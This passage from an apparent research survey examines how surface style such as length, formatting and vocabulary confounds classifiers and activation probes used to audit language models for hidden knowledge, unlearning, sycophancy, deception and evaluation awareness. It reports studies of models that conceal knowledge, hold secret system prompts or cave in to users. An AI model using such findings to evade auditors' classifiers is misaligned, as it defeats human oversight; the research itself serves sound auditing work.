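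They put the gap between the two kinds of concealment down to fluency. Stories from the fine-tuned models had an average perplexity of 5.57, compared with 4.01 for the prompted ones, and contained 228 different three-word sequences instead of 314. The second measure also depends on length, since a shorter story has room for fewer sequences. Neither difference is large next to the variation between stories. If both measures followed normal distributions, which is a crude assumption, perplexity would tell the two kinds of story apart with an AUROC of

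$$\Phi\left(\frac{5.57-4.01}{\sqrt{5.48^2+3.95^2}}\right) \approx 0.59,$$

where 5.48 and 3.95 are the standard deviations. The count of sequences would give about 0.65. Neither comes anywhere near 98%.

Human readers did not find the fine-tuned stories obviously broken either, whereas anyone could have recognised Yi's strings of reserved tokens. After seeing labelled examples, ten graduate students were right 70% of the time about a model trained with direct preference optimisation and 64% of the time about a prompted one. With roughly a hundred judgements of each, the difference could be due to chance.

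So something other than collapse probably helped the classifier identify the fine-tuned models, and it may have been a style they picked up from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. A third of their training examples were ordinary requests with answers from Alpaca, included to preserve general abilities. Another third were short factual answers that followed the password. The original models had no such training. A shared style would also explain why the classifier transferred so well, because every fine-tuned model learned from the same general examples, whatever its topic or architecture. Testing the classifier on a model with the same training but no hidden knowledge would have checked this.

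The prompted models lack a similar comparison. They had a system prompt and the originals had none, so the 63% accuracy may reflect the presence of any instructions, not specifically instructions to conceal. Still, these stories were fluent and the classifier did somewhat better than chance, which is modest evidence that detection does not require damaged text. An accuracy of 63% is also more useful to an auditor than it looks, because Ashok and colleagues judge a model by the majority verdict on its outputs. If each verdict were right 63% of the time, for both kinds of model and independently of the others, the majority verdict across 51 outputs would be right about 97% of the time.

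In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, prompted concealment became harder to detect as the models grew, while models fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation remained easy to detect at every size. The classifier could not detect prompted concealment at all in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, even in the easier arrangement. It gave every story from these models the same label, which may mean that it failed to learn rather than that there was nothing to find, though larger classifiers did no better. The trend with size is the opposite of the one that Chen and colleagues report for RMU. The Qwen3 comparison is the better evidence about size because it stays within one family, but it concerns a system prompt and not unlearning.

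For the same reason, these experiments cannot settle the objection that prompted them. Results from a fluent model with a system prompt do not show what a classifier would do with a fluent unlearned model. The closest example is still Yi after RMU, which showed no measurable change in perplexity but which a text classifier recognised 96% of the time on exam questions. Finding out what that classifier relied on would require comparing the unlearned Yi with a Yi fine-tuned in the same layers on harmless text, using answers of the same length and layout from both.

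## Measuring how much surface style predicts

To measure how much a classifier such as the one for Yi relies on style, an experimenter can remove features from the text and train a new classifier on what remains, train a classifier on surface features alone, or change the style of finished outputs and see whether the predicted labels change. Most results so far come from identifying which model wrote a text or whether a person wrote it. They show how predictive style can be, but it may be less predictive in a particular audit.

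### Stripping the text down

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They fine-tuned an encoder on 10,000 answers from each model to classify which model wrote an answer. Its accuracy on new answers was 97.1%, compared with 20% by chance. They then altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

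| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 85.5% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

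Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument, but the classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. Most of the information it needed was in how often each model uses particular words. For example, ChatGPT favours "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often refers back to the prompt with "according to the text". For the markdown test, Sun and colleagues kept the headings, lists, bold and italic marks and code blocks, and replaced everything else with "xxx". The result still has as many list items as the original answer, so it probably contains some information about length too.

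Markdown alone gives 73.1% accuracy, but removing it along with all punctuation lowers accuracy by only two points, because the words contain much of the same information. These figures therefore can't be read as a breakdown of the 97.1%. They also don't show which clues the original classifier used, since each version had a new classifier.

Much of the difference in formatting between models seems to come from training them as assistants. Classifying the assistant versions of four open models by markdown alone gave 77.7% accuracy, against 25% by chance. For the base versions of the same models, which mostly write plain text, accuracy was only 38.5%.

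### What survives a paraphrase

A paraphrase can leave a lot of style in place, so the classifier's score of 91.4% after paraphrasing doesn't prove that it had found something deeper than style. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, ChatGPT answers a question about loneliness with eleven numbered points, each with a bold label, and a closing remark. The paraphrase also has eleven numbered points with bold labels, in the same order, and its closing remark is nearly the same.

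Summaries remove most of this layout, yet the 58.1% accuracy is still far above chance. The models evidently differ in what they include as well as in how they write it. But a tendency to explain in detail is still something any reader can see in the text, and a system prompt could produce it.

Accuracy was near chance, at most 59.6%, when Sun and colleagues applied the recipe to pairs of sampling methods. They also tried five temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is, and accuracy was 37.9%. They call this marginally better than the 20% expected by chance, though it is nearly twice as high. At least for pairs, then, the recipe does not always give high accuracy, which makes the 97.1% more meaningful as evidence of origin.

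### Newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2024. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) repeated it with eight newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. With eight models, chance accuracy is 12.5%. In the table, "layout features" means length, formatting, punctuation and repetition, and "stripped" means without formatting, punctuation, capitals or the first and last words.

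| Text | Layout features | Counts of words and character sequences | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Stripped | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the layout features by only four points, which confirms that it mostly preserves layout. Combining the two treatments lowered accuracy more than either did alone, but accuracy was still over four times the chance level.

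Accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. On one set of prompts held out from the classifier's training, accuracy was 95.3% for requests for arguments or advice and 35.9% for requests to rewrite a given text. A model that has to stick closely to a source has fewer chances to show its own habits. An auditor could use rewriting prompts to find out how much of a classifier's accuracy depends on the model being free to write in its own way.

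Modarres and colleagues also classified an intervention directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems using LoRA, which keeps the original weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a compact update $\Delta W$ to add to them. They then ran each model with weights $W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ increased, the fine-tuned model became easier to tell from the original, although neighbouring strengths of Llama remained almost indistinguishable. The overall pattern was the same whether the classifier used layout features, word counts or embeddings, so surface style alone tracked the strength of this intervention at least roughly.

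The most recent models can do this kind of classification without being trained for it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which model had written a text, without giving it a list of candidates. It named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reasons that it and other models gave included punctuation, such as curly quotation marks and a missing comma before "and" in lists for GPT models, and spaces around dashes for Claude. These explanations are a good source of hypotheses about style, but a model may cite a clue that didn't affect its answer.

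### A classifier that sees only style

A style-only baseline receives only surface features. If it does almost as well as the full classifier, the full classifier's accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything beyond surface style.

In the most thorough example, *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten datasets of scientific writing, each containing texts by people and by language models. They computed 27 features of every text, such as average word and sentence length, vocabulary variety, and the frequency of commas, digits, capitals and line breaks. None of the features identifies specific words. They then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to separate the human texts from the machine ones using these features.

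The reported scores are macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of that class's texts the classifier finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right, and macro-F1 is the average across classes. With two equally common classes, it is usually close to accuracy. The style-only baseline scored between 0.833 and 0.997. On three datasets of abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, it scored at least 0.951, while the highest score from any of three proper detectors was 0.868.

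A pipeline artifact explains this result. The human abstracts still had the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters. The machine abstracts came from an API as unbroken blocks, with a median line length of about 480 characters. In two of the three datasets, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Searching for a double space therefore classifies 99% of the texts correctly. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave every text the same line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes, the baseline's score on the arXiv abstracts fell to about 0.74.

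In the third dataset, a later release, double spaces were about equally common in both classes. But 90.6% of the human abstracts contained line breaks, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones, and the baseline still scored 0.951. Removing one artifact may do little if another gives the same information. Length, a commonly suspected confound, was a weak predictor here, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64.

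On the seven other datasets, standardising the format lowered the score by at most 0.027. In three of these, the classes had almost the same format, but the baseline still scored between 0.83 and 0.94, largely because average word length differed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference between human and machine prose, so a detector of machine writing may legitimately use it. An auditor could not as readily rely on a difference in word length between the refusal-tuned and unlearned versions to support a claim about mechanism.

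A style-only baseline shows which clues are in the data, but not whether a particular classifier uses them. One of the three detectors that scored below the baseline was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder whose tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) discards line breaks and extra spaces. RoBERTa, a similar encoder whose tokenizer keeps them, scored between 0.995 and 0.997 on the same abstracts, matching or beating the baseline. But it had learned little else, since on four datasets without this artifact it scored 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label.

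Standardising the format before training raised RoBERTa's average on those four datasets to 0.652 but lowered its scores on the arXiv abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried giving less weight to training examples that the style-only baseline classified confidently. That failed on the arXiv abstracts because the baseline was confident about nearly all of them, which left almost nothing to learn from.

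### Word counts against activation probes

Researchers use activation probes to find information that may not be visible in the text, so they need to know how well a simple text classifier does on the same task. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied models that abandon their position as soon as the user objects. They trained probes to separate these sycophantic responses from responses in which the model kept its position. As a control, they trained a logistic regression on weighted word counts from the same responses.

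For Gemma 3, the word counts had an AUROC of 0.97 on factual disputes and 0.91 on matters of opinion, compared with 0.98 and 0.93 for the probe. Differences in wording probably explain why the word counts did so well. In Baez and colleagues' examples, Gemma gives in with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and holds firm with "Okay, I understand you disagree." Length cannot explain the result, because they had balanced the average length of the two classes. For Llama 3.1, the gap was wider, at 0.88 and 0.84 for the word counts against 0.91 and 0.92 for the probe, so there is a better case that Llama's activations added information.

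Word counts also work well for some other targets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.98 for toxic language and for attempts to get round a model's safety training. For toxicity, the AUROC rose from 0.84 with 500 labelled examples to 0.90 with about 5,000. Giving the word-count baseline fewer examples than are available will therefore make the probe look better than it is.

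Word counts did about as well as chance in *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), which tested whether classifiers could recognise the sentence where a reasoning model commits to deceiving. Merrill and Srivastava placed models in five situations where deception is advantageous, including a card game with bluffing and the sale of a used car. At various points in a model's reasoning, they generated 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. A sentence counted as a commitment to deceive if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. They then tested the classifiers on a situation absent from the training data. Across four models, classifiers using word counts had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54, and those using the models' activations had one between 0.645 and 0.714.

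The two results are not directly comparable, because Baez and colleagues tested their word counts on the same kind of conversations as the training data, while Merrill and Srivastava tested theirs on unfamiliar situations. The words that signal a bluff at cards are of little use in a car sale, so their word counts might have done much better on familiar situations. But Merrill and Srivastava tested the activations on the same unfamiliar situations, and the activations clearly contained information that the word counts did not capture. A more capable reader of the same text might still have found that information, a possibility discussed in a later section.

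Filtering the data can also weaken a baseline. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a word-based classifier to find and remove training examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the answer. This precaution is sensible, but a low baseline score on the filtered data is weak evidence of how well a word-based classifier would do on ordinary text.

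### Gain beyond style

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that reads the prompt and always guessing the most common class. The amount the probe adds is its accuracy minus that of the stronger baseline.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows why subtracting one classifier's score from another's can mislead. Suppose a model's activations record a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a classifier that sees only the word would do better than one that sees only these activations. Subtracting the first score from the second would give a negative number, even though the activations contain exactly the information that the word lacks.

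Their solution is to give the baseline's information to both classifiers. For an intervention classifier, let $Y$ be the condition, $S$ the surface features and $X$ the full output, usually in the form of an embedding. The gain beyond style is

$$G = H_V(Y \mid S) - H_V(Y \mid S, X).$$

Here $H_V$ is the lowest average loss that any classifier in a chosen family $V$, such as all linear classifiers, can achieve with the given input. The loss on one output is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave the correct condition. A classifier that always gives 50% to each of two conditions has a loss of 1 bit. In practice, the experimenter trains one classifier on the surface features with zeros in place of the embedding and another on the features and the embedding together, then compares their losses on new prompts.

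The two methods give different results on the earlier word-count example, where length alone was 69% accurate, content alone 60%, and the best combination 71%. The loss falls from 1 bit for guessing to 0.839 bits with length and 0.804 bits with length and content, so the gain beyond style is correctly positive, though small, at 0.035 bits. Subtracting the style-only accuracy from the content-only accuracy gives −9 points, which wrongly makes content look worthless.

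The choice of method also changed a real result. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted scores, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers. When they instead included the baseline in both classifiers, they found that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while the rest persisted into deeper layers.

The gain depends on which surface features the experimenter includes in $S$, because any style missing from $S$ counts as "beyond style". On one dataset of computer-science abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy's 27 features scored 0.940, while simple word counts scored 0.999. If $S$ contained only those 27 features, an improvement from ordinary vocabulary would appear to go beyond style.

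The gain also depends on the family of classifiers. The surface features are computed from the output, so a classifier with unlimited power would learn nothing from them once it had the full text. A linear classifier might be unable to compute the number of words from an embedding, so it would benefit from having the count. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the information is stored. With too little training data, the classifier with the larger input may overfit, and the estimated gain can be negative even though the true gain cannot.

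Information that style and content share is counted entirely as style. If unlearning shortens an answer by removing facts, the answer's length already indicates part of what is missing, so the gain will understate how much the content matters. Because length is a post-treatment variable here, a gain near zero would not show that the classifier had found only an artifact. A large gain would not identify the mechanism either, since it could come from any text feature outside $S$, including the topics a model tends to bring up.

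### Changing the style and nothing else

An experimenter can test whether a classifier relies on style by editing the style of an output and running the classifier again. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this with what they call format counterfactuals. For each dataset, they measured the format of the human and machine texts, including line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes. They then replaced the format of a machine text with the typical format of a human one. A program checked every edit to confirm that both versions had the same letters and digits in the same order.

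A classifier might change its answer after any edit because it is unstable. The control is a placebo edit, which puts the same text in the typical machine format. It disturbs the text in a similar way to the edit being tested, but doesn't move it towards the human class.

Let $T$ be the set of machine texts that the detector originally labelled correctly. For a text $x$ in $T$, let $x_H$ be the version in human format and $x_M$ the placebo version. The net score is

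$$\mathrm{ARS}_{\text{net}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\Big(\mathbf 1[D(x_H)=\text{human}] - \mathbf 1[D(x_M)=\text{human}]\Big),$$

where $D$ is the detector's decision and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. (ARS stands for Artifact Reliance Score.) For example, if the human format reverses 60 of 200 correct decisions and the placebo reverses 10, the net score is $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$.

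Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested three public detectors that had not been trained on these datasets. The first column shows results for a detector of ChatGPT text, and the second for OpenAI's detector of GPT-2 text. The third detector is RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing model designed to evade it.

| Dataset | ChatGPT detector | GPT-2 detector | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 arXiv abstracts | 45.3% | 34.3% | 17.7% |
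| M4 arXiv abstracts | 57.9% | 23.0% | 5.4% |
| COLING-2025 arXiv abstracts | 42.3% | 34.7% | 11.5% |
| CHEAT (abstracts with no difference in format) | −1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| IDMGSP (line breaks mostly in machine texts) | −33.9% | −0.5% | 3.5% |

Changing only the line breaks and punctuation in the arXiv abstracts reversed about half of the ChatGPT detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of the placebo.

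These percentages can exaggerate, because they cover only texts that the detector got right. The ChatGPT detector recognised just 32% to 44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts, and it may have recognised some of them because of their format. Those are the texts that a human format would affect most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a measure that covers all the machine texts and uses the detector's score $s$, its estimate from 0 to 1 that a machine wrote the text. They subtract the average drop in score after the placebo from the average drop after the human format. The original score cancels out, which leaves the average of

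$$s(x_M) - s(x_H).$$

The ChatGPT detector's score changed by between 0.20 and 0.27 on the arXiv abstracts. The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of reversed decisions, but those numbers match the change in score. RADAR's score changed by close to zero, so the reversals in its column probably come from the choice of texts.

The IDMGSP dataset of paper introductions is the best check on the method because its artifact is in the opposite direction, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones. The ChatGPT detector's net score on this dataset was −33.9%, but it should still have been positive if the results came merely from which texts the detector got right. The machine format, which has the line breaks here, reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, while the human format reversed only 7.9%. The detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing,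 regardless of who produced them.

The detectors used line breaks as evidence of a human author but did not use their absence as evidence of a machine. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave human texts the machine format, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. An auditor should therefore edit the outputs of both conditions, because editing only one might miss the effect.

The style-only baseline predicted well where these reversals would occur. Across the ten datasets, its score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ChatGPT detector's net score, which did not correlate significantly with word counts. However, the baseline did not predict how badly newly trained detectors would do on other datasets, and ten datasets are too few for a precise estimate.

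Editing a text can also show that a suspected clue has little effect on a model's verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models in 9.5% of its explanations for texts written entirely by people. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that contained dates. At most four of Claude's verdicts changed on whether a person or a machine had written the prose, and at most four changed on who had supplied the ideas. Rerunning the same prompt on the unedited texts changed about as many. The edit had more effect on the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changing 30 of its verdicts about ideas.

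The auditor could measure how the refusal-tuned and unlearned versions format their answers, then rewrite each version's answers in the other's format. As a placebo, the auditor would also rewrite each version's answers in its own format. If swapping the formats often reverses the classifier's labels, the classifier relies on layout, though that layout may be an effect of the unlearning.

### Why vocabulary is harder

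An experimenter can change line breaks without changing any words, and a program can verify that. No comparable edit exists for vocabulary, because shortening the average word means replacing words, and even close synonyms can differ in meaning, tone or precision. If the classifier then changes its answer, the cause could be the style or the content. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore could not use their edits to test the three datasets where word length was the main clue. They suggest that the method could extend to paragraphs and lists, which an experimenter can also rearrange without changing the words.

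A language model could rewrite the answers in another vocabulary, but it would add words it tends to use, and no automatic check can confirm that it kept the meaning. Deleting a stock apology is easier to verify, but it removes content from the model's answer to the user. An experimenter may have to go back to the model itself to vary wording independently of the intervention, as Kim and Kim did.

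## Making conditions alike in style

An experimenter can make conditions alike in style before or after collecting the outputs. Before collection, they can control the training data, prompts and settings. Afterwards, they can only discard some of the text, alter it or adjust the classifier's scores. The earlier controls do less damage but leave more of the style in place.

### Controls at collection

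The basic control is to run every condition through the same pipeline, with the same prompts, chat template (the markup that separates the system prompt, user messages and assistant messages), sampling settings, token limit and text-cleaning program. This removes pipeline artifacts but not any style that the intervention causes. It fails if the settings differ without anyone noticing, as when Fafuła's edited Gemma came with an outdated template.

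It is therefore worth checking which model and settings actually ran. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han fine-tuned a Qwen model to give short, plain answers in Korean and compared it with the original. For one set of tests, Han read the settings back from the running servers, confirmed that they differed only in the model's name, and queried each server for the model it was running. Without this check, a connection left over from another project would have returned normal-looking answers from the wrong model. Han did not make the check for a second set of tests, on investment advice, and could not establish afterwards which model had produced which answers. An intervention classifier trained on answers attributed to the wrong model would learn from wrong labels.

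A shared token limit is a good control only if it is high enough for every condition. Otherwise, it can cut off far more answers from one condition than from another. In one case, 74.6% of the original model's answers to general questions reached a 700-token limit, compared with under 1.3% for the fine-tuned versions. When Han raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for a sample of 150 answers, none reached it.

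Cleaning every text the same way, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did with line breaks, quotation marks and spaces, removes layout artifacts without changing any words, but differences in headings, lists and vocabulary remain.

The prompts can also ask for the same form of answer in every condition. Amram's asked for two or three sentences of plain text, which limits formatting as well as length. If the prompts define the classes, the experimenter can write them in matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, built from 16 such pairs, for whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The prompts in each pair had the same task and similar style and length, and differed only in wording that suggested a test or a real request. Such matching controls only the features that the experimenter thought of.

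Equalising vocabulary is harder. Amram filtered out every answer that mentioned animals, nature or trains, so that no answer would openly reveal its hidden system prompt. The filter removed 48% of the answers from the model told to love owls, but only 2% of those from the model with no prompt. The owl-loving model's remaining answers, about half of its output, were not typical of it.

Amram then applied the control during collection by telling the models not to mention their animal. The filter now removed only 2% of the owl-loving model's answers. With 30 answers at a time, the AUROC for telling an owl-loving model from an eagle-loving one fell from 0.82 to 0.56, so words or habits of style associated with each bird probably provided most of the signal. But the two tests differed in more than vocabulary. The extra instruction also changed the system prompts that the method was trying to identify,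 and Amram changed the descriptions used for scoring to match.

### Matching the training data

If the intervention is fine-tuning, the experimenter can control the style of the training examples. Kim and Kim's training sets, which differed only in the opening of each refusal, are a good example of how to control refusal wording. Length has been harder to control. Han trained four kinds of model on the same prompts with the same recipe, changing only the answers, and measured how often each model answered ambiguous questions about social groups. The correct response to these questions is that the answer is unknown.

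| Training answers | Change in answer rate, three runs (percentage points) | Median output (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original long answers | −1.4, −1.6, −1.6 | 1,294 |
| Long answers cut short | −0.6, 0.0, −0.9 | 1,306 |
| Short rewritten answers | +1.3, +0.5, +0.7 | 115 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.6, +1.7, −2.5 | 195 |

The models trained on the original long answers are a control because they had the same amount of fine-tuning without the new style. Their answer rate fell, while the rate of the models trained on rewritten answers rose, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the rise. Chen and colleagues had no such control for their classifier of unlearned models.

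Controlling one feature of the training answers repeatedly changed another. Truncating the long answers did not shorten the outputs, and it lowered the share of training answers with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5% and the share with clarifying questions from 33.7% to 8.7%. The last kind of training set restored those features and produced short outputs. But 15.2% of its answers ended with a question, compared with 3.1% of the rewritten answers, and its three runs varied too much to show which feature mattered.

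### Matching on length after collection

If the collected texts still differ in length between conditions, the experimenter can keep a subset in which they don't. Histogram matching sorts the texts into bins by length and keeps the same number from each condition in every bin.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched prompts by length to examine activation probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test. These probes classify prompts, not outputs or interventions. The test prompts came from benchmarks such as MMLU and had a median length of 248 characters, while the ordinary prompts were users' opening messages to a chatbot and had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins, each holding a similar share of the prompts, and drew the same number of user prompts for each bin. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

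A probe trained on the length-matched prompts labelled 98.8% of the benchmark prompts as tests and none of the user prompts. Length could no longer explain this difference, but the benchmark prompts also had a distinctive format. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. Rewriting the user prompts in a formal, academic tone without that structure had almost no effect. The probe had evidently learned the format of benchmark questions despite the matching on length.

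The same probe labelled none of the conversational test items it was given as tests. This is weaker evidence, because each item was only the first line of a dialogue from a reasoning benchmark and might not be recognisable as part of a test.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The probe labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts as tests, and all of the conversational test items. This shows that a probe can use the activations to separate the groups without relying on format alone. It is less clear that the probe learned the purpose of a prompt. It could have learned to recognise the sources, because both groups of user prompts came from one collection and the probe's test data came from the same sources as its training data. The conversational items were also shorter than the rest, so the probe could have used length.

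Matching can also discard nearly all the data. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared reasoning prompts with factual questions. In the first two datasets, length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994, and pairing prompts of nearly equal length left 20 examples. Nabi added two more datasets and matched in bins ten tokens wide, which kept 400 of 97,477 prompts. Length alone still gave an AUROC of 0.66, probably because prompts in the same bin could differ by several tokens. Word frequencies gave 0.99, so the activation probe's score of 1.00 was weak evidence that the probe detected reasoning.

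The remaining data can still mislead. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 answers from each of the refusal-tuned and unlearned versions, and the unlearned version now writes much longer answers, often with an invented detail about the person.

| Words in answer | Refusal-tuned | Unlearned | Kept from each | Unlearned answers with an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 700 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
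| 50–99 | 220 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 100–149 | 60 | 300 | 60 | 50% |
| 150 or more | 20 | 600 | 20 | 80% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 65% |

Matching discards 82% of the answers. Answers under 50 words fall from 70% of the refusal-tuned version's output to 11% of its matched sample, and answers of 150 words or more fall from 60% of the unlearned version's output to 11% of its matched sample. The auditor is now comparing unusually long refusals with unusually short answers from the unlearned version.

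Invented details appear in 65% of the unlearned version's full output but in only 35% of its matched sample. Suppose the refusal-tuned version never invents details. A classifier that labels an answer "unlearned" if it contains an invented detail would then be 82% accurate on the full data and about 68% accurate on the matched data. The auditor might conclude from this drop that the classifier relied on length, although it never used length.

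*Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same difficulty in matching men and women on physical strength. Matching discards the strongest and weakest people, which reduces statistical power and narrows the range of cases the classifier learns from.

A less wasteful approach is to match only the test set. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, select a test set in which the confound and the label are unrelated, and train on the remaining cases. The classifier may still learn to use length, but doing so can't raise its test score. If length and condition are too closely related, however, repeated draws of the test set pick nearly the same cases. In the auditor's example, every full matched sample would contain the same 20 long refusals. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend measuring how much repeated draws overlap.

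### Stratifying and regressing out length

Stratification compares answers only with others of similar length. The experimenter calculates the AUROC within each length bin and averages the results. This can use more of the data than matching, but a bin with answers from only one condition contributes nothing.

Wide bins also leave some of the effect of length in place. *UMAS* (2026) introduces a score that predicts whether a team of language models has answered a question correctly. Dividing the questions into four bins by response length lowered the score's AUROC from 0.745 to 0.693. Length alone still had an AUROC of 0.560 within the bins, down from 0.663, so it may explain part of the score's remaining predictive power.

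Narrower bins remove more of the effect but contain fewer examples. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, combines bins with regression. It increases the number of bins until the score and length are almost uncorrelated within each one, while requiring at least 25 pairs of positive and negative examples per bin. It then removes any remaining linear trend within each bin. The method reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so even a useless score will usually be slightly above 0.5.

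Regression can also remove length in a single step. If answer $i$ has score $s_i$ and length $\ell_i$, the experimenter fits a straight line to the scores and keeps the difference

$$r_i = s_i - (\hat a + \hat b\,\ell_i).$$

Adjusting scores linearly for length removes the linear relation between score and length, but leaves any curved relation and every other feature of style. A simple check is to apply the adjustment to length itself, whose AUROC must then be exactly 0.5, as it was in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. In the same analysis, a probe's AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.510. Both values are close to chance, but adjustment can raise AUROC as well as lower it, if the scores' relation to length had made the ranking worse.

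Amram had a particular reason to make this adjustment, because the method adds up a difference in log probability over every token of an answer, so a long answer can get a large score just by being long. In every comparison except that of the owl-loving model with the unprompted one, regression changed the AUROC for sets of 30 answers by at most 0.05, and the largest change was an increase. For the model with a secret wish to harm the user, the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.93.

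However, the regression cannot rule out wording as a confound. For owl-loving versus eagle-loving models, adjusting for length lowered the AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.81, but the AUROC was 0.56 when the models were told not to mention their animals.

Some experimenters instead regress length out of every input feature before training the classifier. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this can put the confound into the features. In an extreme test on bank customer data, they used the label itself as the confound. Removing it should have made prediction harder, but the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The AUROC reached 0.99 even when they first shuffled every feature, which destroys any real information about the label.

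Counts of rare phrases could easily cause this problem in text. Suppose each answer contains either one apology or none, and the fitted line predicts $0.2 + 0.004\,\ell$ apologies for an answer of $\ell$ words. Subtracting this prediction changes the count for an answer without an apology from 0 to −0.52 if the answer has 80 words, and from 0 to −0.64 if it has 110. A classifier that can treat negative values separately can then recover the exact length of every answer without an apology.

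Hamdan and colleagues saw such leakage with decision trees, neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, but not with logistic regression. With weaker, more realistic confounds, they found signs of it in five of ten datasets. They recommend shuffling the features, repeating the adjustment and checking that the classifier then does no better than chance, but this check misses some cases.

Regression can also remove too much. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted people's ages from brain scans with an average error of 4.8 years. After they regressed out a confound, fitting the regression on the training data only, the error rose to 8.2 years, which is worse than the 7.1 years for a model trained on shuffled ages. With a test set in which age and the confound were unrelated, the error was 5.1 years. The scans contained information about age beyond the confound, but the regression had also removed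 information that age and the confound shared. An auditor whose classifier falls to chance after such an adjustment should therefore try a matched test set before concluding that the classifier used only length.

### Masking and rewriting

Masking a stock apology can leave traces of it, a paraphrase tends to keep the layout, and an exchange of formats keeps the vocabulary.

For refusals, the auditor can swap the opening templates that the unlearned and refusal-tuned versions usually use. As a placebo, the auditor replaces each opening with another from the same version. If the classifier's labels follow the openings, it relies on the template. The swap doesn't change the explanation after the opening, and it may create combinations that neither version would write, such as an apology followed by a cheerful full answer.

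Rewriting can add artifacts of its own. Some of Devbunova's rewritten prompts accidentally included a filled-in answer. The probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The artifact had hidden part of the probe's reliance on format, so experimenters should inspect rewritten text even when the result looks reassuring.

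The most drastic rewrite replaces every response in both conditions with the same sentence. A classifier that reads only the responses must then fall to chance accuracy, whether it had used style or content, so an auditor learns nothing about it from this rewrite. The rewrite is more informative with an activation probe, because a model's activations on a fixed sentence also depend on the question before it.

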